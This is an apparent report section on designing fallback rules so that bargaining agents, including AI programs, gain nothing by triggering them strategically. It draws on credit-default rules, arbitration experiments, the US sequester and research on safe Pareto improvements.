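Total costs are weaker evidence than offers. Graf, Quaglia and Wolak (2020), in *(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance*, found that Italian redispatch costs during the spring lockdown were 73 percent higher than in the same period of earlier years. A model fitted to 2017–2019 data predicted a rise of only 26 percent. They attribute the gap to new opportunities for plants to exploit their position, but say that unusually low demand may also have made the grid harder to run safely. A designer who saw more fallbacks than expected would be similarly unsure whether agents had triggered them strategically or had honestly failed.

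The operator of an agent platform could apply the Italian method to its own logs if refunds or compensation varied for reasons unrelated to real faults. If compensation were higher in winter, when ice also causes faults, the operator could not tell from the logs whether ice or compensation had caused a rise in failures.

### A rule based on the debtor's finances

In credit markets, committees of market participants decide whether each default counts, which determines whether sellers of protection have to pay. After Hovnanian planned a default, which a settlement eventually prevented, lawyers told IFR, a financial news service, that these committees could not judge the intention behind a default.

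The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) therefore added a condition about the company's finances. A missed payment no longer counts if it neither results from nor results in "a deterioration in the creditworthiness or financial condition" of the company. According to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020), the change took effect on 27 January 2020 for swaps on companies but not on governments. More than 1,300 market participants agreed to apply it to existing contracts.

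ISDA (2019) concedes in its March draft guidance that nobody can observe the cause of a default directly, so the committee has to infer it from signs, none of which is decisive alone. Signs of an arranged default include that the company had enough cash to pay, that an affiliate held the unpaid debt, and that the deal's essential purpose was to benefit a swap holder. Signs of an ordinary default include a failed attempt to refinance and unpaid debt held by several parties.

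Hovnanian's plan would probably have failed this test, because the company had the money and owed the payment to its own subsidiary. Other strategic defaults could pass:

- A deliberate default counts if it damages the company badly enough. The words "result in" let a clerical error count if it sets off a real crisis, but they also cover sabotage that does the same.
- The condition applies only to missed payments, so it does not cover a creditor that pushes a company into bankruptcy.
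- A company in real distress can hide a side deal. The draft guidance places no duty on the committee to investigate, and lets it presume that the condition is met unless it has information to the contrary.

The draft also deliberately permits some strategic defaults. Lenders with swaps may reject a rescue that would make their protection worthless. If a company misses a payment so that these lenders can collect on their swaps and will then accept a rescue, the committee should generally treat the rescue as the purpose of the missed payment. The default is strategic by this report's definition, but it may prevent a bankruptcy.

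The condition can also exclude honest defaults. If a software fault delays a payment and the company quickly corrects it without further harm, buyers of protection may receive nothing. LSTA (2019), the trade association for the loan market, noted that the proposal left much to the committees' discretion. ISDA saw some benefit in uncertainty, because a company and its lender have less to gain from arranging a default that may not trigger a payout.

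### How often an accusation is wrong

Even a fairly accurate test can produce many false accusations when most triggers are honest. In an invented example, 10 of 50 triggers are strategic, and a test catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest ones. It flags 8 strategic triggers and 4 honest ones, so a third of its accusations are false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
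|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 12 | 38 | 50 |

The test flags 12 triggers as strategic, but 4 of them are honest, so a third of the flags are wrong. If only 2 of the 50 triggers were strategic, the same test would on average flag 1.6 strategic triggers and 4.8 honest ones, so three quarters of the flags would be wrong.

A flag is therefore a better reason to investigate than to punish. If each flag carried a penalty, an agent that reported ten real hazards would expect to be penalized once, and might start withholding reports of ice.

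A second test can reduce false accusations. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, makes its mistakes independently, and the designer acts only when both tests flag a trigger. In the original example, both tests would flag on average 6.4 strategic triggers and 0.4 honest ones, so about 6 percent of accusations would be wrong, but the designer would miss 3.6 strategic triggers instead of 2. Two tests that rely on the same faulty ice sensor would not be independent and would give much less protection.

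The designer also needs triggers with known causes to measure how accurate a test is. These can be created by building some agents to seek the fallback and introducing real faults into the work of others. Agents built to seek the fallback may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so in training, so the measured 80 percent could be too high.

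## Designing a fallback that agents do not want to trigger

At the loading dock, firm 1's program refused both plans because it would get 7 if the slot closed. A designer could reduce that payoff, charge whichever agent caused the closure, require several agents to agree to a closure, rule out a new deal afterwards, or make the payoff hard to predict. Each option removes some reason to trigger the fallback but also has a drawback, often for honest agents.

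### Lowering the fallback payoff

If firm 1's payoff from a closed slot is less than 4, its program does better by running either plan. But firm 1 also gets this lower payoff when a lost message closes the slot.

Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, compared a harsh fallback with a mild one. Fifty pairs of students divided 100 chips, worth 24 cents each, in 12 rounds with the same partner. In each round, both players proposed a division, saw the other's proposal, and either accepted it or kept to their own. If both kept to their own, half of the pairs got nothing. The other half went to a simulated arbitrator, who gave both players the same number of chips, 45 on average and never more than 50.

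| Fallback | Disputes, rounds 1–6 | Disputes, rounds 7–12 | Chips lost per round, early | Chips lost per round, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either player | 18.0% | 6.7% | 18 | 6.7 |
| Arbitration | 36.7% | 22.0% | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The last two columns show the dispute rate multiplied by the chips destroyed per dispute, which was 100 without arbitration and about 10 with it. The harsh fallback halved early disputes but wasted about five times as many chips, so a designer who only counted fallbacks would pick the more wasteful rule.

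No player could get more from arbitration than from an even split of the chips, so the pairs who ended up in arbitration had been holding out for more. Disputes became rarer with practice under both rules, but more slowly with arbitration. Bolton and Katok call this slower learning a narcotic effect.

A harsh fallback can also change who gets the better deal. The table applies two earlier results to four possible fallbacks at the dock. The split comes from Nash's formula, u₁ = 5 + (d₁ − d₂)/2. The last two columns show the highest chance of a closed slot that each agent would accept to hold out for 6 rather than concede for 4.

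| Fallback payoffs | Agreed split of 10 | Agent 1's limit | Agent 2's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6.5 to 3.5 | 67% | 33% |
| (0, −3) | 6.5 to 3.5 | 33% | 22% |
| (2, −4) | 8 to 2 | 50% | 20% |
| (3, 3) | 5 to 5 | 67% | 67% |

Taking 3 from each firm leaves the split unchanged. Taking 1 from firm 1 and 4 from firm 2 makes the closed slot worse for both, yet firm 1 gains 1.5 in the negotiation. A harsher fallback strengthens whichever party suffers less from the change. Even an equal fine can have this effect, since it may be trivial for a large firm and ruinous for a small one.

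Raising firm 2's fallback payoff to 3, as in the last row, may be a gentler solution. Both firms still prefer either plan to a closed slot, and neither has an advantage. However, somebody has to pay firm 2 the extra 3 whenever the slot closes.

### The budget sequester

The United States Congress tried a deliberately unacceptable fallback in 2011. The Budget Control Act created a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats to agree on ways to reduce the deficit. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, automatic spending cuts, known as the sequester, would follow. About half the cuts would come from defence and the rest from other programmes. The defence cuts were meant to be intolerable to Republicans and the domestic cuts to Democrats.

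The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress later delayed the cuts by two months, but they began on 1 March 2013 and took about $85 billion from that year's budget.

The sequester was worse for both parties than many possible compromises, but each party compared it with what the other would accept. Republicans largely opposed tax increases, and the sequester contained none. Democrats opposed a deal made up only of cuts, but the sequester spared Social Security and Medicaid, two of the largest benefit programmes. Suppose each party valued the sequester at −5 and the other side's final offer at −6. Both would refuse the offer, even if a compromise worth −3 to each was possible.

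A harsher sequester might have forced a deal, but it would also have been less believable, because Congress could always repeal or soften it. When the cuts put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave in April 2013, flights were delayed across the country, and Congress passed a law within a week to end the disruption. A budget deal that December eased the cuts for the next two years. The cuts also did little harm to the negotiators, since they fell mostly on agencies, their staff and the public.

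This does not prove that either party wanted the sequester. Each may have expected the other to give in, which would make it a case of failed coordination. Either way, the designers relied on the fallback being terrible in general, but it needed to be worse for each side than the offer available to that side.

### Penalties that make a party speak up

An unattractive fallback can also prompt someone to reveal information. When a contract leaves something out, courts often fill the gap with a standard term. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ayres and Gertner (1989) argued that the law should sometimes choose a "penalty default", a term that at least one party would dislike, so that this party has a reason to raise the matter before signing.

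American sales law provides an example. A court can supply a reasonable price if a contract omits one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity, which amounts to setting the quantity at zero. The parties can easily write down a quantity, whereas a court would have to guess.

Another example is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. Suppose most customers lose 10 from a delay and a few lose 200. Customers with 200 at stake would have little reason to mention it if the carrier always owed the full loss, but if the carrier owes only 10, they have to tell the carrier and pay for extra care.

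The same idea could apply to the dock. A closed slot would pay 3 unless a firm had declared an urgent cargo in advance and paid a higher booking fee. Firm 1 could then no longer claim afterwards that the closure had cost it 7.

A penalty has drawbacks: it can hit a party who didn't know about the rule, and it can create a new reason to trigger the fallback. For example, a seller who regrets a deal can walk away if the contract omits the quantity. The legal examples are also disputed. In *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), Eric Posner argued that other explanations fit them better.

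### The penalty rule

Instead of making the fallback worse for everyone, a designer can charge the agent that triggered it strategically. Let *g* be what the agent gains from a strategic trigger, *p* the probability that the designer detects it, and *F* the penalty. The agent expects to gain g − pF, so the penalty deters it only if

pF > g.

With a gain of 1 and a detection probability of 0.5, the penalty must exceed 2.

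Detection also makes mistakes. If the designer wrongly punishes a share *q* of honest triggers, each honest trigger costs the agent qF on average. Since F has to exceed g/p, this cost is more than

qg/p.

If *q* is 10 percent, an agent that triggers the fallback honestly loses at least 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average. An agent that detects ice on the ramp, and would lose less than 0.2 if nobody acted on it, is better off saying nothing. Raising the penalty as a precaution makes this problem worse. Better detection helps because it allows a smaller penalty. If *p* is 0.8, the penalty only has to exceed 1.25, and the minimum average loss from an honest trigger falls to 0.125.

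The designer could compensate honest agents by paying a bonus of qF for every trigger. But strategic agents would collect the bonus too, so the condition becomes pF > g + qF, or

F > g/(p − q).

In the example, the penalty now has to exceed 2.5, and the bonus is at least 0.25 per trigger. Honest agents break even and strategic ones lose. As *q* approaches *p*, the required penalty grows without limit. Collateral in an atomic swap is an extreme case in which *p* and *q* both equal 1, because any trader who stops loses the deposit.

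The rule also assumes that the designer knows *g*, but an outside bet, like the swaps in the Hovnanian deal, can raise the gain without the designer seeing it. Penalties are also limited by what an agent has to lose. If firm 1 has posted a deposit of 1.5 and nobody can collect more, deterring a gain of 1 requires a detection probability above two thirds.

### When nobody can tell who was at fault

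Penalizing the agent at fault requires identifying it. Suppose the slot opens 90 percent of the time when both programs negotiate in good faith, and 40 percent of the time when either one stalls. The log records only whether the slot opened. Closures rise from 10 to 60 percent whether firm 1's program or firm 2's is stalling, so a thousand days of logs would be enough to tell that one of them was stalling but not to identify which one.

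Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, worked out what a record has to reveal. Their agents meet repeatedly and see a public signal, such as the log entry, that depends on their actions and on chance. For each action that agent *i* could take while everyone else sticks to the plan, write down the probability of every possible signal as one row of a table. Then do the same for agent *j*. Two of their conditions concern these rows:

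- *Individual full rank* means that no row of an agent's own table is a weighted combination of its other rows, so each of its actions leaves a distinct statistical trace.
- *Pairwise full rank* means that when the two tables are combined, the only overlap is the row in which both agents stick to the plan. If the agents have mᵢ and mⱼ actions, the combined table has rank mᵢ + mⱼ − 1.

Each program at the dock has two actions, negotiating or stalling, so pairwise full rank requires a table of rank 3. A table's rank cannot exceed its number of columns, and a log that records only "open" or "closed" provides two. Collecting more data does not add columns, so the log needs to record more detail, such as which program the system was waiting for when the slot closed.

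| | Slot opens | Closes while waiting for firm 1 | Closes while waiting for firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both negotiate | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Firm 1 stalls | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Firm 2 stalls | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The three rows are now independent, so the condition holds. The designer can make the firm that held things up pay *F* to the other. If both negotiate, each pays as often as it receives, so neither loses anything on average. A firm that stalls pays half of the time and receives a tenth of the time, so it loses 0.4*F* on average. If stalling gains the firm 1, *F* has to exceed 2.5 to deter it.

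With the original log, the designer could only fine both firms whenever the slot closed. Stalling raises the chance of a closure by 50 percentage points, so a fine above 2 would deter it. But the slot also closes 10 percent of the time when both firms negotiate, so each would lose at least 0.2 per slot on average even if neither stalled. Identifying the firm at fault lets the designer move money from one firm to the other instead of fining both.

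Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, under conditions of this kind, sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it. The result depends on having listed every action the agents can take. If firm 2 can delay a message so that the system appears to be waiting for firm 1, the record looks the same as if firm 1 had stalled, and the payment then gives firm 2 a reason to delay the message.

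Sometimes better records would not help. If each program names its own favourite plan, the log shows what happened, but either program could have prevented the closure by giving way. The designer has to decide in advance who should yield, for example by having the firms take turns.

### Shared triggers and final fallbacks

Requiring several agents to trigger the fallback prevents any single agent from causing it for its own benefit, but it also slows the system's response to danger. Suppose three programs each detect ice 80 percent of the time, independently of one another. If one report is enough to close the dock, it closes 99.2 percent of the time when there is ice. Requiring two reports lowers this to 89.6 percent, and requiring all three lowers it to 51.2 percent.

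The threshold should count owners rather than programs, since one firm might run several programs. Aurelius got past Windstream's 25 percent threshold by buying more than half of the notes. With only two agents, a shared trigger also needs a rule for when one refuses and the other doesn't. If the rule is that the willing agent's plan goes ahead, firm 2 can impose plan B just by naming it.

Making the fallback final removes another incentive to trigger it, the hope of a better deal afterwards. Non-renegotiable options protected sellers in this way. Finality can also reduce the leverage a fallback gives. If firm 1 can get its 3 only by ending the talks for good, and nothing else can end them, the 3 is an outside option and the firms split the 10 evenly instead of 6.5 to 3.5.

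If the fallback is final, nobody can correct a mistake. If a faulty sensor closes the slot, both firms lose a delivery they could have made ten minutes later. Finality also doesn't deter an agent that prefers the fallback, because an agent that wants 7 from a closed slot has no wish to reopen it.

### Unpredictable fallbacks and arbitration

Uncertainty can make a fallback less attractive without lowering its average payoff. Suppose the closed slot pays firm 1 either 7 or 1, with equal chances. A program that maximises its expected payoff values this gamble at 4. An agent that dislikes risk might accept a certain payoff below 4 to avoid it. For example, if the agent values each payoff at its square root, the gamble is worth about as much to it as a certain 3.3.

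Arbitration has tested this idea. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any settlement. Critics feared that arbitrators would split the difference, giving each side a reason to keep its demands extreme. In final-offer arbitration, best known from baseball salary disputes, the arbitrator must choose one side's final proposal. Supporters hoped that the risk of losing outright would push the two sides to settle.

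The first experiment to compare the rules with a simulated arbitrator found the opposite. *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990; published in *Econometrica* in 1992) drew the arbitrator's idea of a fair award from the same distribution under both rules. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. The gap was 10 percentage points, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024). But within conventional arbitration, disputes were less common when awards varied more, so uncertainty did seem to have some effect.

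Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, pointed out a flaw in the 1992 comparison. Participants in the conventional version saw a list of 100 possible awards, while those in the final-offer version saw past pairs of offers and the arbitrator's choices. The two groups may therefore have formed different ideas of how much awards varied.

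Dickinson gave all 48 pairs of students the same kind of list. Each pair played 20 two-minute rounds, each over $2, with five under each of four rules: no arbitration, conventional, final-offer, and a combined rule. The combined rule worked like final-offer arbitration if the arbitrator's preferred award lay between the two offers, and like conventional arbitration otherwise. It led to the most disputes, although it should have created the most uncertainty and the fewest disputes. Conventional arbitration had the fewest disputes of the three arbitration rules, but all three led to more than no arbitration, where disagreement left both players with nothing. The difference between conventional and final-offer arbitration was statistically significant in only some of the analyses.

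Dickinson suggests that the bargainers were too optimistic. Uncertainty worries cautious people, but it also leaves room for wishful thinking. In related experiments with 30 pairs, where the true average award was 500 on the bargaining scale, one side expected 466 and the other 524, each erring in its own favour. At the stakes of the 2004 experiment, these beliefs would be worth $1.17 and $1.12, a total of $2.29 when only $2 was available.

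The order of events matters too. Dorobiala and colleagues ran 1,530 negotiations with 204 students. One player knew whether their claim was strong or weak, and the other made a single settlement offer without knowing. Arbitration cost each player 75 cents.

| Rule | Dispute rate |
|---|---|
| Conventional arbitration | 41% |
| Final-offer, settlement talks before the proposals | 56% |
| Final-offer, settlement talks after the proposals | 37% |

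The difference between 41 and 37 percent was not statistically significant. Earlier experiments had mostly held talks before the proposals, whereas the American Arbitration Association's standard rules allow time for talks afterwards. A proposal can be a clue to how strong a claim is, and Dorobiala and colleagues found that players with strong claims settled much more often when the proposals came first. Much of the apparent weakness of final-offer arbitration may therefore have come from holding talks before the proposals.

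A simpler improvement is to tell the parties what to expect. Dickinson's review *Alternative dispute resolution* (IZA World of Labor) reports that a non-binding recommendation before arbitration reduced disputes, even when the arbitrator later ignored it. The recommendation reduces uncertainty, which should encourage disputes among risk-averse parties, but it also corrects their optimism, and that seems to matter more.

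All of this evidence comes from people, mostly students playing for small sums. A program that maximises its average payoff would be indifferent to risk, and it might not have the students' optimism. Before relying on an unpredictable fallback, a designer would have to test whether unpredictability deters the agents.

### Limiting the opportunity in advance

Another approach is to restrict what agents can do before the fallback becomes profitable. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues, October 2025) models this as a defence against gaming in the Dutch electricity grid.

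In one simulation, a company manages the charging of 15,000 electric cars. It buys power a day ahead, and if its plan would overload a cable, the network operator pays it €100 per megawatt-hour to charge less. The company can game the system by planning to charge when the cable is already busy, such as between 17:00 and 19:00, and then getting paid to charge less.

The operator's defence is a connection agreement, under which the company gets cheaper network access in return for accepting occasional limits. The game has three steps:

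1. Before the day-ahead market closes, the operator can cut the company's maximum charging power for up to three hours, from 12 to 2 megawatts at one site and from 6 to 2 at the other.
2. The company submits its charging plan.
3. The operator pays for any further reductions needed to protect the cables.

With three hours of limits, the agreement reduced the operator's average redispatch cost for 27 June 2023 by 24.4 percent when the operator ignored gaming and by 31.0 percent when it anticipated gaming. With five hours of limits, the reductions were 27.5 and 43.1 percent. The company's costs hardly changed. They fell by about 2 percent when the operator anticipated gaming and set three hours of limits, because the limits prevented some gaming that would have lost the company money. Without limits, gaming raised the company's average costs that day by 16.4 percent, because the day-ahead price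 turned out to be close to the €100 the company received.

The 24.4 percent saving is weak evidence of deterrence. The operator that ignored gaming applied its limits between 14:00 and 16:00, when cheap power would have caused congestion anyway. The extra saving from anticipating gaming is a better measure of the defence, and with three hours of limits it was 6.6 percentage points.

The model also makes the operator's task easier than it would be in practice, because it includes only one company and both sides know each other's aims and costs. Van der Holst and colleagues therefore treat the results as upper bounds.

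Among other defences, price caps narrow the gap that makes gaming profitable but do not close it. Monitoring works less well if a false plan looks plausible. Randomly varying which bids the operator accepts has worked in models with many participants, but local networks rarely have that many.

Capacity limits have their own drawback, because the operator has to set them before it knows the demand. In a companion paper, *Risk-Aware Congestion Management with Capacity Limitation Contracts and Redispatch*, van der Holst, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note that operators have to forecast demand 16 to 40 hours ahead. If they restrict too much, they pay for capacity they did not need, and some drivers may be unable to charge their cars.

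### Matching the choice to the motive

| Choice | Works best against | Main weakness | Cost to honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the agent's fallback payoff | Preference for the fallback | Can strengthen a party that suffers less | Honest failures hurt more |
| Charge the agent at fault | All three motives | Needs a record that identifies the agent | Wrongful penalties discourage alarms |
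| Require several agents | Any agent acting alone | Collusion, or several agents with one owner | The system misses some hazards |
| Make the fallback final | Triggering to get a new deal, and some leverage | Does not stop an agent that prefers the fallback | Nobody can undo a mistake |
| Vary the payoff | Preference, if the agent dislikes risk | Little effect on agents that maximise the average | Similar cases get different results |
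| Limit actions in advance | Preference for a predictable fallback | Needs good forecasts | Restrictions on legitimate use |

The desire to harm a rival is the hardest motive to remove by lowering payoffs. With a fallback of (3,0), agent 1 refuses plan A if it gives firm 2's loss a weight above 0.75. Changing the fallback to (2,−4) lowers that threshold to 0.5, because the closed slot now hurts firm 2 more. Changing it to (3,3) instead raises the threshold to 3. Protecting the victim can therefore work better than lowering both payoffs, as long as the victim still gets less from the fallback than from an agreement.

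When a fallback also serves as an alarm, deterring strategic triggering conflicts with safety. Charging a fee and requiring several agents to act together would discourage strategic triggering, but a safe system lets any agent stop it immediately and for free. A designer can ease this conflict by separating the stop from the compensation. Any program could close the icy ramp immediately without paying a fee, but firm 1 would receive compensation only after an inspection confirmed the ice, so it could not profit from a false alarm.

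It doesn't stop an agent that wants to delay a rival, because the delay itself harms the rival. Giving the delayed firm the next free slot would reduce that harm, but not always eliminate it. After that, the designer has to choose which error to tolerate. If an unreported icy ramp causes a loss of 100 and a needless closure causes a loss of 5, accepting up to 20 needless closures to prevent one accident is worthwhile.

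## Reducing the damage without changing the bargaining

The remedies in the previous section are meant to make agents trigger the fallback less often. Another line of research is about making a breakdown less harmful without changing the threats.

Suppose the dock's fallback is (3,0) and each program insists on its own firm's plan, so the slot closes. The firms could have agreed beforehand to split the 10 evenly. But if each firm expects the other to give way, each expects to get 6, so neither will accept 5. Each also has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

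Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, proposed a way around such disagreements. The parties agree on a different game to play, rather than on an outcome. The new game has the same strategic structure, and each of its outcomes is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome of the original. A party that expected to win still expects to win, so it loses nothing by agreeing. This is a safe Pareto improvement, safe because it needs no forecast of how the parties would have played. In the 2022 version, the parties act through representatives, such as AI agents, and jointly instruct them to consider only some actions and to score the outcomes differently from the parties themselves.

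The argument needs two assumptions that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider plausible in many settings (*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, 2025). The first is that deleting an action that is always worse than some other action doesn't change how agents play. The second is that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale used for each player's payoffs, like temperatures given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

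### A milder game of Chicken

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. In the paper's version, player 2 can also concede. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
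| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede on its own. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, and the players can use a binding agreement to reach it.

Under the agreement, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers at the same time. The words affect the outcome only through the agreement, which specifies what the players must do next. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a token game.

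| Who writes "dare" | Original payoffs | What the players then do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −9, −9 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 | 5, 1 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 | 1, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 | 3, 5 |
| Neither | 3, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 | 4, 4 |

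Every payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. The winner's 5 stays at 5 and everything else rises.

In the first row, where both players have written "dare", the agreement makes them crash five times in twelve, even though player 2 could concede and they could share the 8. The agreement is designed to keep some risk of a crash so that the players have the same reasons for and against daring as before.

### Whether a milder crash invites more crashes

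An obvious objection is that a crash that costs less deters less, so the players will dare more often. Let *p* be the chance that the other player dares. In the original game, daring beats swerving if

−9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > *p* + 3(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* is below one sixth. In the token game, the condition is

−2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

and the limit is again one sixth. A player that dares against another darer now loses 5 by it instead of 10, but a player that dares against a swerver gains only 1 instead of 2. The agreement has halved both sides of the calculation, so a player with any given belief about its opponent makes the same choice as before.

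This reply fails if only the crash improves. The table compares the equilibrium in which both players choose at random.

| Version | Dare if *p* is below | Chance that both dare | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1/6 | 2.8% | 2.67 |
| Token game | 1/6 | 2.8% | 3.83 |
| Only the crash changes, from −9 to −2 | 2/5 | 16% | 2.20 |

In the last row, no outcome is worse than in the original game, but both players end up worse off because they crash nearly six times as often. A designer who makes a fallback less harmful without changing the other payoffs risks this result.

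Even a complete rescaling works only if agents ignore the absolute size of the payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld did not test this behavioural assumption on people or AI agents. Language models cooperate more when a prompt describes a game as sharing between friends, even though the payoffs are the same, so they may also behave differently when payoffs are rescaled.

The reply also covers only what happens inside the game. If staying out yields 3, a player that expects 2.67 from the original game will avoid it, but it would enter the token game, where it expects 3.83. Crashes could then become more common even though the crash rate per game is the same.

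### Keeping a promise to crash

The improvement is safe only if the players cannot renegotiate the crash, which is when they would most like to escape the agreement. Suppose everyone knows that if both write "dare", they will tear up the agreement and share the 8 equally. A player who writes "dare" then gets 4 if the other writes "dare" and 5 if the other writes "swerve", while a player who writes "swerve" gets 3 and 4 respectively. Both therefore always write "dare" and get 4 each. The total is good, but a player that had expected to win 5 would never have signed.

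The payments need enforcement too. Player 2 gets nothing from conceding unless player 1 pays, so it has to trust player 1 or see the money in escrow first.

These promises are at least easy to check. The main example in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) is a dispute between two countries over a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each country writes down whether it would send its navy or only announce a claim, and both then carry out a lottery that the agreement attaches to that pair of answers. An observer can see the answers, the public random draw and what the countries did, so a court or the countries' reputations can enforce the deal.

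The 2022 version is harder to verify because each party must confirm that the other's representative follows the altered scores. This may be possible if the representative is a program whose workings both sides can inspect, but it seems impossible when people or organisations make the decisions themselves.

### Payments and outside buyers

The Chicken example relies on an action that nobody would normally take, but payments can sometimes help without such an action. In a version with no option to concede, where player 1 gets 6 for winning and player 2 gets only 5, Sauerberg and Oesterheld change each of player 1's payoffs from *v* to 0.8*v* + 1.2 and leave player 2's unchanged. Player 1's payoff from a crash is then −6 instead of −9, but player 2 gains nothing.

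Under their conditions, payments between the firms achieve nothing at the dock. Plans A and B both produce the maximum total of 10, so raising one firm's payoff from either plan would lower the other's. Firm 1's payoffs of 6 and 4 must therefore stay the same. A rescaling that leaves two different values unchanged leaves every value unchanged, so the payoffs from the closed slot must still be (3,0).

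An outsider can break this deadlock. The firms sell a certificate in advance, let their programs bargain as usual, and commit to run plan A if the programs fail to agree. In that case, the firms keep only the 3 and 0 they would have received from a closed slot and give the other 7 to whoever holds the certificate. The programs face the same payoffs as before. If a buyer puts the chance of failure at 10 percent, the certificate is worth 0.7, and by splitting that price equally, each firm gains 0.35 whatever happens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, with a willing buyer, this scheme works in nearly every game except those in which the total payoff is fixed.

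However, the certificate is a bet on failure, like the swaps in the Hovnanian deal, so its holder would gain by bribing a program to refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the buyer cannot influence play. They also assume that the firms make no other commitments before the sale, since the firms could use these to make failure more likely and so raise the price. Finally, they assume that the price doesn't change what the firms believe about each other. An escrow account could hide the price until play is over.

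### How often an improvement exists

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, with payoffs between 0 and 1. They measured the gain in the players' total payoff, assuming that all outcomes left after removing the dominated actions were equally likely.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Games in which both players can gain | Average gain |
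|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on one outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Altered scores for representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Token game | 9.0% | about 8% | 0.046 |
| Token game, and players may destroy some of their payoff | 10.6% | about 8% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Payments make improvements about five times as common, but in 71 percent of the games where they work, only one player can gain. The other player has no reason to object but little reason to make the effort. The games have random payoffs, unlike real negotiations, so the results are better for ranking the methods than for predicting how often they would help.

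The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and this recreates the original bargaining problem on a smaller scale. Payments make the disagreement worse because they can shift the gains from one party to the other.

### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial answer to this disagreement. Each side submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. In the paper's example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Agreeing on slot 1 gives payoffs of (3,1), slot 2 gives (1,3) and slot 3 gives (1,1). If each assistant insists on its own favourite, they name different slots, so there is no meeting and the payoffs are (0,0).

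A renegotiation program tries to replace such a result before it happens:

1. It works out what both programs would do under their ordinary instructions.
2. If the result is wasteful, each program gives a set of better outcomes that it would accept. This set can depend on how the other program chooses its own.
3. If the sets overlap, a rule that both programs share picks an outcome from the overlap.
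4. If the sets do not overlap, both programs follow their ordinary instructions.

The last step lets a party accept some improvements without accepting every demand. An assistant can agree to replace a missed meeting with slot 3 and still refuse slot 2.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each party can do at least as well by its own estimate if it uses a program that accepts certain extra outcomes. If all parties use such programs, each gets at least its payoff in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. This minimum is 1 for each side in the meeting example. In the dock example with fallback (3,0), it is 4, the payoff a firm gets from its rival's favourite plan. They also show that a higher guarantee is not possible in general.

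The guarantee assumes that the parties know all the payoffs, can read each other's code exactly, and choose the more accommodating program when otherwise indifferent. Most importantly, it also assumes that each party is certain the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the extra outcomes to its set.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that there is no obvious reason to punish a program that is otherwise the same. But the safety net may change what the parties ask for. Once a missed meeting turns into slot 3, an assistant that insists on its favourite slot gets 3 if the other yields and 1 if it doesn't, while yielding never gets it more than 1. Both assistants then have a reason always to insist, so they would meet at slot 3 for a total of 2. Without the safety net, one of them might have yielded, for a total of 4. The proof does not rule this out because it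 assumes that each party's beliefs about the other's program stay fixed. The reply from the Chicken example doesn't apply either, since raising only the (0,0) outcomes is not a rescaling.

### Giving threats a harmless target

One party can also limit the damage on its own. Suppose Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob has told the AI agent that handles such demands to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, she gets what she wanted. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she still loses $100, but Bob loses nothing.

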